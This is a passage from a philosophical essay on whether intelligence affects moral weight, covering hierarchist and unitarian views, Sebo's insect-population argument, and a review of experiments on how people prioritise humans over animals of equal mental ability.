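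On the average view, the second plan is better even without a status weight, because an average of −50 is better than one of −100. The view also implies that a world containing only the thousand typical workers would improve if the government added the ten thousand engineered ones, since the average would rise from −100 to about −55. Parfit used a similar case, in which everyone's life is hellish, to argue against the average view.

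A hierarchist might answer that these scores only rank outcomes and that what people should do is a separate question. Kagan could say that creating people to suffer is wrong whichever outcome is less bad. That reply would cover the government's choice but not a rescuer's. Suppose both groups already exist, nobody designed the second, and a leak of the waste will hurt them as in the table. A doctor has enough antidote for either group but not both. With a weight of 0.1, the doctor should send it to the thousand and leave the ten thousand to suffer.

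The hierarchist could apply the weights only to killing. Killing a typical human would then be worse than killing an engineered one, but the workers' pain would count in full. This is close to the view McMahan held in *The Ethics of Killing*, and it removes the incentive to design people whose suffering counts for less. It also concedes nearly everything unitarians claim about pain.

Another option is to discount only benefits. This gives both results most people want, since World A beats World B by 50,000 to 6,000 and the second plan for the waste remains five times worse than the first. Kagan's case of the happy mouse and the unhappy human is also about benefits, so his best argument for weights still applies.

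Discounting pleasure but not pain causes trouble because most lives contain both. An engineered human with 30 units of pleasure and 20 of pain has a life worth living, at +10. If we count the pleasure at a tenth of its value and the pain in full, the life scores 3 − 20 = −17, and we would have to call it a disaster. We could instead discount the life as a whole, and only when it is worth living, so that +10 becomes +1. But if an engineered human whose life would have been at +20 suffers a burn of −10, the score falls from 2 to 1, so the burn counts as only −1. This discounts pain, which the hierarchist was trying to stop doing. Limiting the weights to killing avoids this problem and looks like the safer fallback.

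### Very many, very simple sufferers

Counting every pain in full also has an uncomfortable result when there are enough sufferers. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, whose title is a pun on Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", Sebo (2023) asks what classical utilitarians should say if we had to choose between creating a population of humans and a population of ants, and the ants would experience more pleasure in total. The utilitarian answer is to create the ants.

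The same arithmetic applies to suffering. Suppose the worst an insect can suffer is −0.0001, a millionth of a human's −100. Eight quadrillion insects suffering that much would match all eight billion humans suffering their worst, a total of −800 billion. Eight quadrillion is less than a thousandth of the number of insects alive.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in principle. People have obvious motives for finding it absurd and are bad at imagining large numbers. But Sebo expects utilitarians to avoid acting on it for now. Nobody knows how to give insects good lives, and most insects die soon after hatching, so it's unclear whether having more of them would be an improvement. Humans may also need to survive so that someone can look after the vastly larger populations that could exist later.

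Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that these reasons are practical and temporary. The reasons would weaken if people learned how to make insects happy, but the principle would still hold. They think anyone who accepts principles like Sebo's should either accept that humans deserve far less priority than they get or give up one of the principles, though they disagree about which.

Sebo also considers beings that probably feel nothing, such as microbes and nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. If there are enough of them, even a very small chance that they suffer slightly could outweigh everything else. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a mugger persuades someone to hand over their money by promising an enormous reward that will almost certainly never come. One response is to ignore chances that small.

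That response shouldn't be applied to the bodies without a cortex that some scientists want to grow. Suppose a company grew a million of them for drug tests, and there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that such bodies could suffer, in which case each would suffer −50. The expected suffering would be 1,000,000 × 0.001 × −50 = −50,000, the same as if a thousand people were certain to suffer −50 each. People in medicine routinely take one-in-a-thousand risks seriously.

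There is a better reply to the insect case than Sebo's practical ones. Suppose each insect were replaced by a typical human with an itch of −0.0001 and no other trouble. Eight quadrillion of these itches would also add up to −800 billion, so on the total view they would be as bad as the torment of eight billion people. Nobody in this version has a simple mind, so the absurdity, if it is one, comes from adding up tiny pains. A hierarchist who adds them up has the same problem. If insect pain is given a weight of 0.1, it would take 80 quadrillion insects to match the torment of eight billion people, which is still less than a hundredth of all insects.

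Someone can therefore hold that equal pains count equally and deny that any number of itches amounts to agony. Regan, for example, denies that we may settle such questions by adding up suffering. This answers the insect case but helps less with the toxic waste case, where the engineered workers' suffering is substantial. A unitarian who looked only at the worst-off individual would choose to create the ten thousand, because none of them suffers as much as a typical worker would. But that reason has nothing to do with their intelligence, and it would disappear if there were 5,000 engineered workers and each suffered −100. A status weight of 0.1 would still favour giving them the job.

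## How people judge humans and animals of equal mental ability

Few people would be comfortable giving the most painful work to humans engineered to have low intelligence because their suffering supposedly counts for a tenth as much. Much of the debate about intelligence and moral weight depends on reactions like this. Caplan wrote on Econlib that the greater importance of intelligent beings' suffering "strikes most of us as highly intuitive", while Curtis and Vehmas are more confident that all humans are equal than they are in any argument against it. Psychologists can find out how many people share such judgements and what they depend on.

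Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, report experiments suggesting that people use two independent cues to judge moral standing: "experience", the capacity for pleasure and pain, and "agency", which covers the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. Earlier research had tied moral standing almost entirely to experience, according to Theriault and Young (2014). Sytsma and Machery suggest that philosophers have split into two traditions because each tradition builds on one of the cues, and if so, both views have intuitive support.

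### Humans and chimpanzees

Typical humans differ from animals in both agency and species, so a preference for humans could come from either. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) separated the two in six studies with 2,217 American participants. In the first, 250 people read about humans and chimpanzees with either "lower" or "higher" mental capacity. Those in the lower group were not self-aware, could not plan or tell right from wrong, and acted mostly on impulse. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same abilities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants said which of two individuals with a fatal disease they should ethically save if there was medicine for only one.

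| First individual | Second individual | Save the first | Equally right | Save the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, lower | Chimpanzee, lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human, lower | Chimpanzee, higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human, higher | Chimpanzee, higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Human, higher | Human, lower | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
| Chimpanzee, higher | Chimpanzee, lower | 48.0% | 51.2% | 0.8% |

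Two thirds of participants chose the less able human over the more able chimpanzee, so species mattered more than intelligence. Intelligence still mattered, since a third favoured the more able individual when both were human, and only one participant in 250 favoured the less able one. The average preference for the more able individual was 0.63 standard deviations from neutral for humans and 0.82 for chimpanzees.

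Participants may not have believed the abilities were equal, so the researchers left out 41 people who rated a chimpanzee's abilities lower than those of the matching human. The pattern did not change when they also left out those who thought chimpanzees suffered less.

A second study, with 253 people, included hypothetical chimpanzees with human or superhuman abilities. When the chimpanzee was more able than the human, 53% of participants still chose to save the human, but 29% chose to save the chimpanzee.

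### What is normal for the species

Cohen would say that the less able human still belongs to a rational kind. Caviola and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. About two thirds of their 559 participants read about an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, and the rest read about monkeys. In one version of the Atlan description, typical Atlans were as intelligent as humans, and a few had severe mental disabilities. In the other, typical Atlans had only basic abilities, and a few were exceptionally clever.

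If the norm for the species matters, people choosing between a human and an Atlan should choose a disabled Atlan from the clever species more often than an equally limited Atlan from the simple species. They did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Across all choices between a human and an Atlan, people favoured the human 55% of the time when Atlans were typically clever and 60% when they were not, which is also not a reliable difference. When the choice was between a human and a monkey, they favoured the human 85% of the time.

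This is awkward for Kagan as well as Cohen. Kagan thinks most people believe that a being has higher status if it could have been a person, and a disabled Atlan from the clever species presumably could have been. The researchers overstate their results when they say these rule out an appeal to species norms. They could have missed a small effect, and they didn't check whether participants had understood each individual's abilities. Still, people seem to care little, if at all, about what is normal for a species.

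Participants in two further studies judged whom a rescuer from another species should save. When everyone involved had human-level intelligence, 56% said a human should save a human over an Atlan, and 40% said an Atlan should save an Atlan over a human. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a member of a third species, 72% said it should toss a coin. Many participants therefore seem to treat species somewhat like family. A father who rescues his own daughter first needn't think that another child's pain matters less, so part of the preference for humans may not be a judgment about moral weight.

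### Injured humans and humans changed by magic

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes experiments whose cases are closer to the injured humans that philosophers discuss. In one, 203 people judged whether it was right to kill ten individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred others of the same kind. Some read about puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain, and others read about patients in a vegetative state who had permanently lost that capacity. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating was 3.10 for killing the patients and 3.80 for killing the puppies.

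People evidently object to killing some humans who can't feel anything, which may help explain the unease about bodyoids. But like the injured schoolteacher, these patients presumably once had typical minds, and they probably had families. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether people object because the patients are human or because they were once persons.

A similar study compared severely impaired humans with chimpanzees of higher mental ability. Participants thought killing the humans was more wrong. The reported averages are 3.64 for the humans and 6.72 for the chimpanzees, but the chimpanzee average is impossible on a seven-point scale with the standard deviation given, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

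*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) used the scenario closest to the case of the engineered human. Participants heard that a magical snowfall long ago had made some humans and monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and that their descendants inherited the change. The less smart ones couldn't speak, plan or solve difficult puzzles, but all of them could feel emotions and physical pain equally. Participants were then told that two boats were sinking and that they could save one.

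When 64 American adults chose between saving a smart person and a less smart one, about 55% saved the smart person, 5% saved the other and 40% couldn't decide, judging by the published average and spread. The 91 Spanish adults also leaned towards the smart person. But when they chose between one smart person and five less smart people, about 68% saved the five and 15% saved the one. Most of them therefore can't have thought that a less smart person's life mattered less than a fifth as much, as a discount close to Caplan's would imply.

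The 58 American children, aged six to ten, were evenly divided between the smart person and the less smart one. Spanish children leaned towards the smart person about as much as Spanish adults did. In both countries, children favoured humans over monkeys less than adults did, and this was generally true even when the human and the monkey were equally smart.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked 622 people, including children aged five to nine, to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Kahane and Caviola report that 61% of adults would save one human over a hundred dogs, while 71% of children would save the dogs. More than a third of children chose a single dog over a human. The children rated the mental abilities of humans and dogs much as adults did, so they weren't simply overestimating dogs' abilities. Paruzel-Czachura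 (2024) found a similar difference between children and adults in Poland.

### Intelligence and the animals people eat

In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) studied whether people apply their own standards consistently. They first asked 59 Americans to imagine scientists on another planet deciding whether to hunt a newly discovered animal, the trablan. When trablans were described as intelligent, 94% voted against hunting them, compared with 61% when they were not.

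This result supports an intelligence-based account less strongly than it appears to, because the researchers didn't tell participants that clever and dull trablans felt the same pain. They note that people who think an animal is more intelligent usually also think it can suffer more. Some participants may have protected the clever trablans because they expected them to suffer more.

The next study gave 143 British pork eaters the same information about pigs, tapirs or trablans. Scores for moral standing ran from 0 to 100. Describing the animal as intelligent raised the score from 62 to 78 for tapirs and from 54 to 77 for trablans, but only from 44 to 53 for pigs, an increase that could be due to chance. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people disregard intelligence in an animal they eat. However, the effect of intelligence was not significantly smaller for pigs than for the other two animals,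 so this study is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Their third study is better. The researchers told 117 people that pigs were either cleverer or less clever than dogs. Some, all of whom ate pork, gave their own view of eating pigs, and others predicted the view of John, a bacon lover who had just learned the same facts. Learning that pigs were clever raised John's predicted score from 29 to 60, but participants' own score only from 33 to 43. This time the difference was significant, and it appeared again when they combined two earlier sets of data. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* describes a later study in which adults showed the same pattern for cows but children did not.

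People expect intelligence to matter to others but give it little weight themselves. They may be protecting their diet, as Piazza and Loughnan think, or they may overestimate how easily facts change other people's minds. Asking vegetarians to predict someone else's reaction and report their own would help separate the two explanations.

### Lives instead of pains

Most of these experiments are about whose life to save, and unitarians accept that death can be worse for a being with more in its future. Singer could save the more able human from the fatal disease and still treat both humans' burns alike. The Atlan study mentioned relieving pain, but in the same question as saving lives and treating illness.

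Some other evidence concerns suffering more directly. In one study that Kahane and Caviola describe, 140 people divided $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals that were equally effective at reducing suffering. On average, they gave $68 to the charity for humans. In another, 208 Oxford students heard about experiments that caused pain but no lasting harm to either human infants or young pigs. Those who heard about infants donated an average of 52p to a campaign against the experiments, and those who heard about pigs donated 21p. But neither study compared humans and animals of equal intelligence, and infants normally grow up to be more intelligent than pigs.

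In 2022 Kahane and Caviola wrote that researchers still needed to test whether people think an identical pain matters more in a human. A direct test could describe two patients, each with a burned forearm. Participants would read that the burns hurt equally, last equally long and leave no lasting damage, and would then say which patient should get the only painkiller, or that it makes no difference. The second patient would be a typical human in one version, a human engineered to have low intelligence in another, and a cow in a third. Comparing the answers would separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of species.

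### Bias or evidence

In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet argues that the belief that humans matter much more than animals is unjustified because of how it arises. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily but do so anyway, and they can reduce the resulting discomfort by deciding that animals matter less. In another paper, Jaquet traces the belief largely to tribalism. Kahane and Caviola set out a general version of the argument, in which people favour humans because of mere species membership, group self-interest and discomfort about eating meat. Since none of these is a reliable guide to what matters morally, the argument concludes that the intuition that humans matter more is no evidence that they do.

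Kahane and Caviola think the first premise is too strong, because people's judgements have several sources and some may be morally relevant. They conclude more modestly that the gap in status between humans and animals is considerably smaller than most people think. They also report that people who favour humans more strongly tend to score higher on racism and sexism (correlations of 0.32 and 0.41), though even the higher correlation accounts for only about a sixth of the variation between people.

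Americans favour humans over chimpanzees and Atlans, which they don't eat, so discomfort about meat doesn't easily explain the preference. Tribalism explains it better. But Setiya and Williams think species membership is morally relevant, and a debunker who just assumes otherwise hasn't given them a reason to change their minds.

A defender of favouring humans can reply that a stable, widely shared judgement is some evidence that the judgement is true. Adults favoured humans in the United States, Spain and Poland, and Wilks and Caviola cite a large international study of driverless cars in which saving humans over animals was one of the two strongest preferences. McMahan gives common intuitions some authority unless collective self-interest or another discrediting source explains them. But self-interest could explain this agreement, because every participant is human. Children's answers don't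 settle the matter either. A six-year-old who saves one dog over one person may be free of a prejudice that adults acquire, or may not yet have learned something about human life.

If the debunkers are right, Setiya and Williams lose much of their support, and so does Curtis and Vehmas's claim that humans are superior to animals. But the argument from species overlap is also weaker. Its case for protecting pigs relies on people's certainty that humans with similar abilities deserve protection, and the same bias may produce that certainty. Kahane and Caviola accept that intuitions about the high status of these humans may also need downgrading. Someone who agreed could end up closer to Frey's reluctant conclusion about experiments on humans.

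If the defenders are right, the judgements count against McMahan's view that killing a human below the threshold of personhood is not much worse than killing a comparable animal. They don't much support Cohen's or Kagan's views, since participants paid little attention to what was normal for a species. They don't much support Caplan's view either. Adults give some priority to saving a more intelligent human, but most of the Spanish adults would let one intelligent person drown to save five who couldn't speak or plan.

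Singer's claim about pain is harder to debunk because it doesn't depend on being certain that humans have a special status. Anyone who has been burned, including the engineered human with the burned forearm, has a reason to think pain is bad that doesn't depend on belonging to any group. A debunker could still say that evolution made people hate pain whether or not it is bad.
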